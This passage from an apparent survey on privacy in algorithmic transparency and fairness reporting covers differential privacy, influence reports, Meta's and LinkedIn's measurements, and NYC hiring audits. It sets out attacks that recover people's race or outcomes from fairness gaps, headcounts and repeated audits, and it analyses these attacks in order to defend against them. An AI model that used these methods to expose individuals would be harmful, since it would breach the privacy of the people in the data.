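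Keeping the method secret also means readers can't tell how wrong the figures might be. *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) argues that uncertainty can't be reliably estimated when the privacy mechanism is hidden. Differential privacy avoids this problem, it argues, because an organisation can publish the whole mechanism without weakening the privacy guarantee. Researchers have used differential privacy to protect influence reports by adding random "Laplace" noise. But that noise hides the records used to calculate a figure, so it would protect Alice no better than it would protect the neighbour with the bus pass.

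The lender could avoid the deception by changing the rule instead of the report. If it actually approved high earners with probability 0.8 and low earners with probability 0.2, the neighbour's confidence would be 80% however many decisions she watched, and the true fairness gap would be 0.12. But out of every 1,000 applicants, the lender would refuse 50 high earners it now approves and lend to 50 low earners it now refuses.

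*Worst-Case Privacy* (Liu, 2025) derives the most profitable rule of this kind for a similar case, in which a credit agency advises a lender whom to approve and wants the advice to reveal little about each borrower's demographic group. Liu limits the ratio between the rates at which the agency recommends rejection for any two groups. The rule sets a range of rejection rates and moves any group outside it to the nearest end. With a limit of two and a range of 15% to 30%, for instance, groups with rejection rates of 10%, 20% and 40% would end up at 15%, 20% and 30%. At the strictest limit, every group has the same rate.

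Liu points out that the result looks like affirmative action, though the motive is privacy. Stricter protection benefits groups that lenders used to reject often and harms groups they rarely rejected. The agency rejects some people in the latter groups only so that a rejection will reveal less about everybody else.

Liu also judges a rule by its most revealing outcome, however rare, rather than by its average effect. The principle is that an exposure that would be unacceptable for everyone is unacceptable for a few. Suppose a lender refuses 1% of low earners and no high earners. If half of its 1,000 applicants are low earners, it refuses about five. The average leak is tiny because the approvals reveal almost nothing about the other 995, but each refusal reveals with certainty that the applicant has a low income.

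### Whether the inference is a breach

The second objection is that publishing a true general rule violates nobody's privacy, even if people use it to draw conclusions about Alice.

The argument became prominent in a dispute over the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau planned to protect its figures with differential privacy. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. Their predictions were as accurate with the protected data as with the 2010 figures, so they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone. Ten privacy researchers replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) that to count such inferences as privacy violations is "to define science to be a privacy attack". Their example was a 40-year-old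 smoker. Anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can conclude that his risk is high, but the studies that established the link did not invade his privacy, since researchers completed them before he was born.

A fair test of privacy therefore needs a baseline that does not count general knowledge as a privacy violation. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) argues that comparing an adversary's beliefs before and after a release does not provide one, because it counts everything learned as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. In *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, Francis and Wagner (2024) propose removing some people from a dataset, analysing the rest as well as possible, and measuring how accurately the analysis predicts facts about the people removed. The analysis cannot have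 leaked their records, so an attack on people in the data counts as a vulnerability only if its predictions are more accurate than this baseline.

Their measure is the attack's gain in precision over the baseline, as a share of the largest possible gain. For Alice's neighbour, precision is 90%, because nine in ten refused applicants earn little. If the baseline is the neighbour's 50% guess before the refusal, the gain is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 80%. But the rule is equally precise for people whose records the lender never used for training, so the outside baseline is also 90% and the gain over it is zero.

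The choice of baseline also changed the interpretation of a real result. Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's history, demographics and genetic markers. An attacker who knew a patient's dose and a few basic facts could use the model to guess a genetic marker 22% more accurately than someone who knew only how common each variant was. But the attack was only 3% more accurate on patients in the training data than on patients outside it. Francis and Wagner conclude that the model is not a privacy vulnerability.

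They make a similar point with the records of about 10,000 bank customers. Using simple models and guessing only when the model was confident, they predicted four of the six categorical attributes of customers outside the data without a mistake, though only for some of those customers. Even perfectly accurate guesses therefore do not prove a leak. They add that overstating the danger leads organisations to withhold or distort useful data. They asked privacy experts, data protection authorities and census bureaus for cases of malicious attacks on anonymised data and found none, though they note that such attacks leave no trace online.

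The warfarin case also shows why critics find this unsatisfying. A patient whose employer works out a genetic marker from her dose will not care whether the model was trained on her records. Francis and Wagner accept that a dataset can harm people outside it, as when an insurer learns that smokers cost more and raises a smoker's premium, but they do not call this a privacy violation. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, question that distinction, arguing that accurate learning about one person from other people's records can disclose private information, and that differential privacy assumes it does not. Seeman and Susser, in *Between Privacy and Utility*, warn that such assumptions, if unexamined, could shield data collectors from liability without protecting people from harm.

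Part of the dispute is about what privacy is for. Liu distinguishes keeping a fact secret from giving each person control over their own data. Suppose 1,000 voters each form an opinion that is 95% likely to be correct, and the majority's choice is announced. The majority is almost certainly right, so a reader can be about 95% sure how any given person voted. This compromises everyone's secrecy, but no single vote made a noticeable difference, so each voter still has control over their own data. Differential privacy protects that control and permits the announcement. A planner who insisted on secrecy would have to blur the result, and Liu finds that the best way of doing so sometimes picks the losing option when the majority is overwhelming. Liu uses the example to show how much strict secrecy can distort a result, not to suggest that anyone should run elections this way.

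The argument about smoking applies to the lender's rule because the rule comes from other people's records, but the refusal comes from Alice's own record. If her income had been high, the probability of a refusal would have been 0.1 instead of 0.9. The differential privacy formula, with Alice's record as the only input, measures this ratio of nine, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.2. The refusal therefore released her data from the start, and people can use the published rule to interpret it.

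This suggests that the lender should publish the true rule and keep refusals confidential, which would protect Alice without misleading applicants or overseers. This approach fails when others can see the outcome, as with a bus pass, or when a landlord or employer can demand to know it.

### Judging privacy by what an adversary does

Two papers from 2026 analyze what a particular adversary would do with inferred information and how bad that would be, rather than whether an inference is a breach in general.

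*Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (Bell, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation that considers two imaginary readers, an honest analyst who wants to learn a general fact and an adversary who wants to learn about the data. Each reader has a loss function, which scores how bad each possible mistake would be, and makes the decision with the lowest expected loss. The organisation picks the release that keeps the analyst's losses low and the adversary's high, with a weight λ for how much privacy matters.

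Whether altering the report helps Alice depends on who sees her refusal, which a percentage alone does not show. Suppose it reaches a landlord who does not want low earners as tenants. If he thinks turning away a high earner is three times as bad as accepting a low earner, he will reject anyone he is more than 75% sure is a low earner. Altering the report lowers his certainty about Alice from 90% to 80%, so he still rejects her. If he thinks it is five times as bad, his threshold is 83%, and the same alteration gets her the flat.

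Bell and colleagues assume that the adversary knows how the organisation chose its release, so this protection lasts only as long as the landlord believes the altered figures. Under the same assumption, withholding only the figures that would help an adversary also fails, because an adversary who knows that policy learns from each gap that the missing figure was sensitive.

Disclosing nothing can do harm in another way. In their simplest model, a quarter of people have a medical condition, and the adversary considers missing a case ten times as bad as a false alarm. This adversary treats everyone as ill when given no information.

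Bon, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive Privacy*, compare the adversary's best decision before and after a release, and require the change to stay small for every adversary in a chosen class. Without this comparison, an adversary who already knew everything would make every release look equally bad. Unlike differential privacy, the approach can give guarantees for releases with no randomness, such as an exact average.

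One of their scores uses the natural logarithm of the probability that the adversary gives to the truth. Suppose Alice has a low income, and her neighbour, who knows of the refusal and roughly how lenders behave, is already 70% sure of it. Publishing the rule raises this to 90%, a privacy loss of ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25. Bon and colleagues show that differential privacy corresponds to the worst case, an adversary who thought the truth almost impossible beforehand. An organisation that plans for this case is guarding against a neighbour who was almost certain that Alice did not have a low income. For that neighbour, learning both the rule and the refusal would multiply the probability of a low income by about nine, a loss of 2.2.

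Both approaches normally count an adversary's mistake as a success for privacy, even when it harms the person concerned. The lender refuses 50 high earners in every 1,000 applicants, and the landlord who sees those refusals turns them away too. This is a serious error by his own loss function, so the organisation's privacy score improves, but those 50 people have lost a flat because of a false inference about them.

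## Influence reports protected by noise

An organisation can also protect the records behind a report by adding random noise, which, unlike the lender's alterations, does not rely on keeping the method secret. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) applied this idea to transparency reports in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, one of the earliest formal accounts of such reports. They define Quantitative Input Influence (QII), a measure of how much each input influences a classifier's decisions, and calculate how much noise would hide the people whose records go into the measurement.

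### Replacing one input at random

Datta and colleagues use the example of a moving company that makes hiring decisions with a classifier and hires 20% of the women who apply. Two of the classifier's inputs, gender and weightlifting ability, are correlated, so the low rate might come from either. The difference matters in US law, where the company might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

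Suppose a company hires everyone who can lift 40 kilograms, half the applicants are women, and 20% of the women and 60% of the men can lift that much. To separate the influence of gender from that of lifting ability, an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with that of a randomly drawn applicant, leaves her other details alone and runs the classifier again. The women's hiring rate stays at 20%, so gender is not what keeps it low. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, the rate rises to 40%, because a randomly drawn applicant has a 40% chance of being able to lift 40 kilograms.

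The influence of an input is the difference between a figure calculated on the real records and the same figure after the random replacement:

influence of input i = Q(real records) − Q(records with input i replaced at random)

Q can be any number that describes the classifier's behaviour, and the choice of Q determines the kind of report. In a group report on women, Q is their hiring rate, and the influence of lifting ability is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. The influence is negative because the women's real lifting ability lowers their hiring rate. In a personal report to a woman the company rejected, Q is her probability of being hired, and the influence is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. In a disparity report, Q is the fairness gap, which is 0.40 on the real records and zero after the replacement, so lifting ability has an influence of 0.40 and accounts for the whole gap.

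A disparity report could show which inputs cause the nationality gap in DWP's referrals. Leaving out a sensitive input often does little to reduce such a gap. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict high incomes from US census data, with and without gender as an input. Without it, the influence of gender fell from 0.036 to zero, but the correlation between gender and the classifier's decisions fell only from 0.218 to 0.215. In another test on the same data, marital status accounted for about 0.09 of the gap between men and women, and gender itself for about 0.07.

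Changing one input at a time can miss an influence. Suppose a bank offers an account only to people who are both old and rich. For a young, poor applicant, replacing age alone or income alone never changes the refusal, but replacing both might. In practice, no single input had any influence on the decision for more than half of the 19,537 people Datta and colleagues examined.

Their solution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The analyst replaces the inputs one at a time, measures how much each replacement adds, and averages over every possible order. If half the population is old, half is rich, and the two are unrelated, replacing both inputs gives the applicant a one-in-four chance of an account. The input replaced second gets credit for the whole quarter, so averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of one eighth in size.

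### How far one person can move a figure

To calculate an influence, the organisation needs a dataset of real people, both to average over and to supply the random replacements. An exact figure can reveal information about these people, as the firm's two pay averages revealed the new engineer's salary. The −0.40 in the refused woman's report means that 400 of the 1,000 people in the dataset can lift the weight. If the company adds one applicant to the dataset and reissues the report, the figure becomes −0.4006 if the newcomer can lift the weight and −0.3996 if not.

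The noise has to be large enough to mask the most that one person's record could change the figure, which is called the figure's sensitivity. A personal report is an average of |D| results, each 0 or 1, where |D| is the number of people in the dataset. Changing one person's record changes only one of those results, so the sensitivity is 1/|D|, or 0.001 for 1,000 people.

To compute a figure for everyone in the dataset, the analyst combines each person's record with each possible replacement, making |D| × |D| combinations. One person appears in 2|D| − 1 of them, as the subject or the source of the replacement, so the sensitivity is just under 2/|D|.

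Disparity reports are more sensitive because they compare rates within groups. If the smaller group has n people, one person can change that group's rate by 1/n. Influence is the difference between the real gap and the randomised one, and one record can push the two gaps in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 2/n. Datta and colleagues' derivation doesn't account for each person also being a source of replacements. By similar counting, this could add up to 2/|D|, which is trivial when the group is a small part of the dataset but not when the two groups are similar in size.

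### Adding the noise

Datta and colleagues add Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. Its scale b, which is also its average size, equals the sensitivity divided by ε. The chance that the noise is larger than t in either direction is e^(−t/b). For the refused woman's report at ε = 1, b is 0.001, so the chance of an error above 0.005 is e^(−5), or 0.7%. She might receive −0.3992 instead of −0.4, and the noise hides the newcomer's contribution of 0.001.

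This satisfies differential privacy because changing one record shifts the centre of the possible results by at most the sensitivity, which equals ε × b. Each shift of b changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e, so a shift of ε × b changes it by a factor of at most e^ε.

The method for adding noise can be public, but the random draws must stay secret. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes a design that adds Laplace noise at ε = 1.2 to explanations from a fraud classifier, using a fixed random seed for reproducibility. A fixed seed is reasonable in an experiment, but in a real release, anyone who had the seed could generate the same noise and subtract it.

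The scale of the noise can also reveal a change in the size of a group. *Formally Private Definitions, Fundamental Mechanisms, and Algorithms* gives the standard definition of sensitivity, which is the largest possible change in the output over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. Datta and colleagues consider only changes from the actual dataset, so the scale for a disparity report depends on the size of the group. If the published scale is 2/271 in one report and 2/272 in the next, a reader can tell that the group has gained a member. The organisation could avoid this by treating every group of 250 to 300 people as if it had 250, which adds slightly more noise than necessary.

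### What sampling adds

Because comparing everyone with everyone is slow, Datta and colleagues calculate influences on a random sample. This also adds protection, since a person whose record is not in the sample cannot affect the result. *Lemmas of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the formula. If each person has a probability p of being in the sample and the calculation on the sample satisfies ε, the guarantee for the whole dataset is

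ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and a 10% sample, ε′ is about 0.16. The privacy gain depends on how the organisation draws the sample. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, notes that using everyone's records with probability p and nobody's otherwise gives no meaningful gain.

Sampling saves time but does not make a report more accurate for the same protection. With a 10% sample of 1,000 records, a personal figure has a sensitivity of 1/100, so the noise at ε = 1 averages 0.01. Sampling strengthens the protection to about ε = 0.16, but if the company used all 1,000 records and set ε to 0.16, the noise would average about 0.006. The extra protection also requires a sample much smaller than the dataset. In Datta and colleagues' speed tests, each calculation used 37,000 samples, more than the 32,561 people in the census data, so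 sampling would have added little or no protection.

### The cost for small groups

Datta and colleagues asked how often the noise would spoil a disparity report at ε = 1, counting a figure as useless if the noise exceeded 0.005. With a sensitivity of 2/n, the chance is exp(−0.005 × n/2). The results in their table are much lower than this formula gives:

| Group in the census data | People | Chance of useless noise, by the formula | Chance printed in the paper |
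|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,124 | 0.0004 | 0.00000000000005 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | 0.07 | 0.00006 |
| Native American | 311 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Other | 271 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

The paper does not explain the difference. Its values for these groups closely follow a different formula, 2 × exp(−0.01n). That formula would fit noise a quarter of the required size, with the resulting chance doubled. Noise that small would provide ε = 4 instead of ε = 1, so one person's record could make a given result up to 55 times as likely, instead of 2.7 times. With the paper's sensitivity, a group needs about 1,200 people before the chance of useless noise falls below 5%.

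In both sets of numbers, the noise is negligible for large groups and serious for small ones, so the figures are least reliable for the minorities that an overseer may most need to check. Gary Howarth of the US standards agency NIST, an author of its 2025 *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, said that small groups "tend to stand out more" and may need more noise. A presentation of the draft guidelines had already listed creating or amplifying systemic bias as a hazard of differential privacy.

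The threshold of 0.005 is strict for a single figure. If an organisation measures a hiring rate of about 50% on 271 people, the typical error from chance alone is 0.03, about four times the average noise of 0.007. This helps to explain why simulated auditors in *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) rarely drew wrong conclusions from noisy group counts for 1,000 people, provided ε was at least about 0.5.

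But a report usually contains more than one figure. The census classifier had 13 inputs, and if a total ε of 1 has to cover all 13 influences, each gets a thirteenth of it and 13 times as much noise. The noise would average 0.002 for the 10,771 women in the data, but 0.096 for the group of 271, which is larger than the 0.09 that marital status contributed to the gap between men and women.

An organisation can reduce the noise by merging groups. The three smallest groups in the table have 1,621 people between them, and merging them cuts the chance of useless noise on a single figure to 2%. *HXAI* (2026) reports a similar benefit for explanations in energy systems. As the noise grew, rankings of the most influential inputs became unstable, but explanations for whole zones kept the most important inputs near the top. However, a merged figure would not show an overseer that a classifier treats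 Native American applicants badly if it treats the other two groups well.

### Many reports from the same records

Each new report calculated from the same dataset reveals a little more about the people in it. In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020) criticise QII, which Zick had helped to design, because they consider the cumulative leak from repeated queries unacceptable.

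Suppose a lender with a dataset of 32,561 people refuses 10,000 applicants in a year and sends each one Shapley values for 13 inputs. That makes 130,000 figures, each with a sensitivity of at most 2/32,561. If the lender wants a total ε of 1 and divides it equally among the figures, the noise in each has an average size of about 8, although no influence can be larger than 1. More refined accounting, which allows a one-in-a-million chance that the privacy guarantee fails, reduces the average to about 0.12, which would still hide many influences.

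The calculation assumes an adversary who sees all 10,000 letters, whereas most applicants see only their own. The lender could add less noise if it were confident that nobody would collect many letters. But an adversary could collect them by submitting invented applications, much as researchers have copied classifiers by requesting enough explanations.

Patel and colleagues use less of the total ε by reusing explanations the organisation has already released. If a new applicant closely resembles an earlier one, the system gives the new applicant the earlier explanation, which uses no additional ε. Otherwise it starts its calculation from the most suitable earlier explanation and needs fewer noisy steps. In tests on census records and film reviews, the system used most of its ε on the first 100 or so explanations. After 4,500, it could produce thousands more from the earlier ones alone, though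 less accurately.

This approach works best for people who resemble many others. When Patel and colleagues drew their test cases from scattered parts of the census data instead of one dense cluster, the system used up its ε faster. Explaining decisions about unusual applicants therefore uses the most ε, just as small groups are the hardest to report on.

### Noise in Meta's compliance figures

Meta uses this kind of noise in figures it must report under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, which had accused it of delivering housing adverts in a discriminatory way. Meta must now keep the mix of people who see each housing advert close to the mix eligible to see it. If men and women are each half of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the views, the deviation is 10%. The deviation by gender must stay within 5% for 78.3% of adverts with at least 300 views.

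Every four months Meta sends figures for each advert to an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta adds noise to each group's view counts, both in these figures and inside the system that corrects the deviations. Meta has not disclosed the privacy parameter ε, even to the reviewer.

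Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the noise matters without knowing ε. If the noise is meant to hide a single view, it changes each count by about one view on average at ε = 1, which is a third of a percentage point for an advert with 300 views. At ε = 0.1, it changes each count by about ten views on average, or 3.3 percentage points, which is most of the 5% allowance.

Imana and colleagues warn that Meta could attribute any discrepancy found by an independent test to the noise. They recommend that future settlements require someone to certify that the company has applied differential privacy correctly. They also question the purpose of the noise, which one of Meta's technical reports says is to prevent outsiders from linking people to their estimated race. Meta makes those estimates from surnames and postcodes with a public method anyone could use. By withholding ε, Meta has given up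 the main advantage of noise over the lender's secret alterations.

### People the noise does not protect

Datta and colleagues' noise protects the people in the dataset from which the organisation calculates the report. It is not designed to protect the people whose records trained the classifier, who may be different people. A record in the report's dataset affects only a few terms of an average, but a training record can change the classifier and therefore its decisions about everyone in the dataset.

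Patel and colleagues describe an extreme training procedure that labels everybody positive if one particular record is present and everybody negative otherwise. Removing that record would move a published approval rate from 100% to 0%, and noise with an average size of 1/|D| could not hide the change. They also show that the noise in their own method gives training records some protection, but that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the dataset used to produce the explanations. A larger dataset therefore makes the report more accurate and needs less noise to protect its own members, but it weakens the guarantee for the people in the training data. Protecting them reliably requires another safeguard, such as training the classifier with differential privacy. The fraud-detection design does not change training because noise inside the trees could ruin the classifier's accuracy.

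A personal report also does not protect the person it explains. Datta and colleagues' sensitivity of 1/|D| covers changes to anyone's record except hers. If she cannot lift the weight, the influence of lifting ability in her report is about −0.4, and if she can, it is about +0.6. Noise with an average size of 0.001 is too small to hide this difference, so anyone who sees the report can tell whether she can lift the weight. Hiding a difference of 1 at ε = 1 would require noise with an average size of 1, which would make the report useless to her as well. Shapley values can also reveal details about the person they explain.

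## Fairness figures that reveal a person's group

Exact figures expose members of small groups most, and noise also distorts those groups' figures most. Someone who compares two exact fairness gaps can learn a particular person's group, much as two pay averages revealed the new engineer's salary. In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023) studied this risk inside organisations that test their own classifiers for discrimination.

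### Who holds what

American lenders cannot ask about race when they decide on credit, but they have to show that their decisions do not discriminate. At many institutions, developers therefore build the classifiers from data that leaves out race and sex, while a separate compliance team holds the complete records. When the developers submit a classifier, the compliance team runs it on test cases and reports the fairness gap. The developers then decide whether to keep the classifier or try another.

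The developers know everything else about the people in the test set, including what the classifier decides about each one. The division is meant to keep them from learning the one missing fact, because a developer who knew people's race could discriminate in ways that a fairness gap does not show. Hamman and colleagues give the example of an advert for expensive housing shown only to high-income White people and low-income Black people. If all four combinations of race and income are equally common, half of each race sees the advert and the gap is zero, but the Black people who could afford the housing never see it.

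### Two gaps and one applicant

Suppose the test set contains 100 people, ten of them from a minority, and the classifier approves half of each group. The fairness gap, here the minority's approval rate minus the majority's, is zero. The classifier rejects Alice, and the developers want to know her group. They submit a second version that approves her and leaves every other decision unchanged.

If Alice is in the minority, the minority's approval rate rises from 5 in 10 to 6 in 10, and the gap becomes +0.10. If she is in the majority, the majority's rate rises from 45 in 90 to 46 in 90, and the gap becomes −0.011. The developers can therefore tell which group she is in from the sign of the gap.

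One query is enough if the developers submit a classifier that approves Alice and refuses everyone else. The gap is again +0.10 or −0.011, depending on her group, and its size also reveals how many people are in that group. A compliance team would probably notice this classifier. Two versions that differ in one decision would attract less attention because their accuracy is almost the same.

Even if the compliance team reported the size of the gap without its sign, the developers could still tell 0.10 from 0.011 and sort everyone into two groups. The smaller group would usually be the minority. Other fairness measures reveal people's groups in the same way. The equal opportunity gap exposes only people with a good outcome, such as those who repaid their loans, because it compares approval rates only among them.

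Rounding works better, but only in large test sets. With 1,000 minority members among 10,000 people, approving Alice moves the gap by +0.001 or −0.0001, which rounding to two decimal places would usually hide. But the developers could approve extra people one at a time until the rounded gap goes up. Only the approval of a minority member can raise the gap, so the last person they added must be in the minority. If they then replace that person with Alice and the rounded gap stays the same, she is in the minority too. This takes many more queries, so a limit on queries would make rounding more useful.

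As Hamman and colleagues point out, a fairness query draws on the protected record itself. Comparing fairness gaps therefore differs from drawing conclusions from general facts, as a developer might by guessing someone's sex from their working hours, knowing that men and women tend to work different hours.

### Recovering everyone's group

Repeating this for everyone takes about one query per person, but developers need far fewer when the minority is small. Hamman and colleagues use compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. The list has a 1 for each minority member and a 0 for everyone else, so in the example it has 10 ones and 90 zeros.

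Many classifiers give each person a probability of approval instead of a yes or no. The developers know all 100 of these scores, so they can convert each fairness gap into the total score of the ten minority members:

minority's total score = 9 × gap + (everyone's total score) / 10

For example, if the second version approves Alice and she is in the minority, the total is 9 × 0.10 + 51/10 = 6, which is the number of minority members it approved.

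Each query therefore provides a clue, such as "the ten people's scores add up to 5.32". There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten people from 100, and a great many of them could fit one clue, so the developers get more clues by submitting classifiers whose scores differ slightly. An optimisation program then searches for the list that fits every clue and whose entries have the smallest total size. If enough of the entries are zero, that list is very likely the true one. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to k × log(n/k), where n is the number of people and k is the size of the minority.

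To test the method, Hamman and colleagues trained a classifier on US census data to predict high incomes, without using race. They made further versions by adding a random number between -0.1 and 0.1 to each score, which left accuracy at about 86%. The test sets contained only Black and White people, with about 10% Black. The method recovered everyone's race with 40 queries for 100 people and 400 queries for 1,000 people. With fewer queries, recovery was only partial. The average of the shares of Black and White people identified correctly was 63% with 25 queries for 100 people and 79% with 300 queries for 1,000 people, compared with 50% for random guessing.

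Forty similar versions could pass for ordinary tuning, but 400 might look suspicious unless the compliance team answers queries automatically. The attack also requires the developers to know who is in the test set, so a compliance team could prevent it by using a test set that the developers never see. However, Hamman and colleagues caution that a different set may not represent the people the classifier was built for.

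### Noise fitted to the data

Hamman and colleagues also propose a defence based on differential privacy. The guarantee covers only each person's group, because the developers already know the other details.

Ordinary Laplace noise must be large enough for the worst possible test set. Among test sets of 100 people, the worst has only two minority members, and moving one of them to the majority can change the gap by 0.51. With ten minority members, such a move can change the gap by at most 0.111. Noise based on 0.111 would be smaller, but its scale could reveal the size of the minority, as in disparity reports.

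Smooth sensitivity, which Kobbi Nissim and two colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise between these figures. The compliance team considers test sets that differ from the real one in one person's group, then in two people's groups, and so on. For each set, it calculates how much changing one more person's group could change the gap, and it discounts the result more heavily the further the set is from the real one. The largest discounted value sets the scale of the noise. Changing one person's group barely changes this value, so the scale reveals little.

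For a single query on n people, with N₀ in the minority and N₁ in the majority, the smooth sensitivity is the larger of

1/(N₁ + 1) + 1/N₀  and  e^(−ε(N₀ − 2)/6) × (1/(n − 1) + 1/2)

The left expression describes the real test set, and the right one is the discounted worst case. The compliance team multiplies the larger value by 6/ε and by a random draw from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than Laplace noise does.

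The benefit depends on the size of the minority. With 100 minority members among 1,000 people and ε = 1, half the answers would be wrong by more than 0.067, compared with 0.35 for Laplace noise. But about one answer in 16 would be wrong by more than 0.67. With ten minority members among 100 people, half the answers would be wrong by more than 0.81. That error is larger than with Laplace noise, and too large for the answers to be useful when the figure is between −1 and 1.

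The reported results are much better than this. For 100 people and 40 queries, Hamman and colleagues give these figures:

| ε | Average error, smooth sensitivity | Race recovered | Average error, Laplace | Race recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | 55% | 0.660 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.012 | 49% | 0.237 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 67% | 0.028 | 47% |
| No noise | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The test set includes so few Black people that a single answer moves the recovery score by about five points. The scores between 43% and 57% are therefore consistent with guessing. On these figures, a compliance team could stop the attack at ε = 10 with an average error of about one percentage point.

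However, the errors are far smaller than the paper's formula implies. For 40 queries at ε = 10, the formula gives noise that would exceed 8 more than half the time. Limiting the answers to the possible range of −1 to 1 would still leave most of them wrong by nearly the maximum. The experiments therefore seem to have used much less noise than the guarantee requires, and the true loss of accuracy is probably much larger. Even a correctly implemented ε of 10 would give little privacy protection, since changing one person's group could make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely.

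### LinkedIn's version

LinkedIn divides the work in a similar way but also encrypts the data. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company compares how its ranking systems treat racial and ethnic groups. About 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. For other members, one team uses surname and location to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each of six categories. The product team holds the ranking scores. The two teams exchange only encrypted data, and nobody decrypts anything except the group totals.

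Encryption hides the inputs, but someone can still infer information from the totals. LinkedIn therefore replaces some survey answers at random before each measurement, keeping the true answer about 95% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 4.5. It also blurs the most confident estimates so that survey answers do not stand out. Osoba and colleagues call 4.5 high for a standalone guarantee and say that the protection comes from combining it with the other measures. LinkedIn deletes the altered answers after each run, so it presumably draws new replacements every time, which would bring the total ε to 9 after two runs.

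LinkedIn also sets minimum population sizes, partly to prevent differencing attacks, in which someone compares figures for two groups that differ by one person. A minimum size reduces each person's effect on the figures but does not remove it. For most LinkedIn members, the comparison would reveal only an estimate that anyone could make, as with Meta's. Survey respondents face a greater risk because it could reveal their actual answers.

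### Audits that employers publish every year

Members of the public have much less power than the developers, since they see one set of figures a year, cannot choose the classifier and rarely know how it treated everyone else. But published audits usually include headcounts, which can reveal a person's group without carefully designed queries.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish such audits if they use automated tools to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year. The employer must publish the number of applicants, the share the tool selected, and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a category's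 selected share divided by the share for the most-selected category.

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) links this exclusion to guidelines from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The exclusion does not protect privacy, because the employer must still publish the category's headcount and selection rate, and anyone can multiply the two to find how many people the tool selected.

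Groups can be small. One of the department's sample tables covers 168 people, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, 75% of whom scored above the median. These men make up 2.4% of the data, so the exclusion would not apply to them. If a tool selects 44% of applicants regardless of group, four people have roughly a one-in-seven chance of all getting the same result. The published rate would then be 0% or 100%, and a reader who knew that one of the men had applied would know his result.

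Deleting a group's row would not hide its figures when the audit also reports totals. In another of the department's sample tables, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. The same audit reports that the tool selected 555 of 1,181 women overall. The other categories of women add up to 548 selected out of 1,164, so if the row were deleted, a reader could recover both numbers by subtraction. To prevent this, the auditor would have to hide a second row as well or merge categories.

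Successive audits can also reveal a person's group when they cover some of the same people. Suppose a firm with 60 employees uses a tool to recommend promotions and considers everyone each year. It reports four Asian women one year and five the next, with every other count unchanged. If Alice is the only person who has joined and nobody has left, her colleagues can tell that the firm recorded her as an Asian woman.

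Hiring audits can reveal outcomes in the same way. The rule allows an employer to use several years of its own data, so each audit may include all the previous applicants. If a category goes from four applicants with a 75% selection rate to five with a 60% rate, the number selected has stayed at three, so the tool must have rejected the new applicant. An employer can avoid this by including only new applicants each year. The rule also permits pooling data from several employers, which makes the comparison much harder because an outsider would have to know about every other change in the pooled data.

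The city may soon enforce the law more strictly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the existing enforcement "ineffective". WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advises companies to expect a more aggressive department and to list the automated hiring tools they use. If more small employers publish audits as a result, more tables will contain groups of three or four people, unless the city sets a minimum headcount or requires employers to pool their data.

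## Explanations that reveal who was in the training data

Fairness figures leak information because a compliance team calculates them directly from protected records. An explanation of a single decision is less directly connected to the classifier's training records, but it describes how the classifier behaves at one exact point in the data. The explanation can differ depending on whether a training record lies at that point.

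*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021; early version 2019) was the first paper to show that an adversary can use this difference for membership inference. The adversary already has someone's record, submits it to the classifier as an ordinary user would, and studies the explanation that comes back. Suppose the debt charity has an online tool that estimates whether someone qualifies for help and explains the answer. An employer could enter a job applicant's details and look for signs in the explanation that the charity trained the tool on that applicant's file.

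### Why members get flatter explanations

Shokri and colleagues focused on gradient explanations of neural networks, which are classifiers made of many layers of simple calculations. A gradient explanation gives one number for each input, which measures how fast the probability of the decision would change if that input changed slightly.

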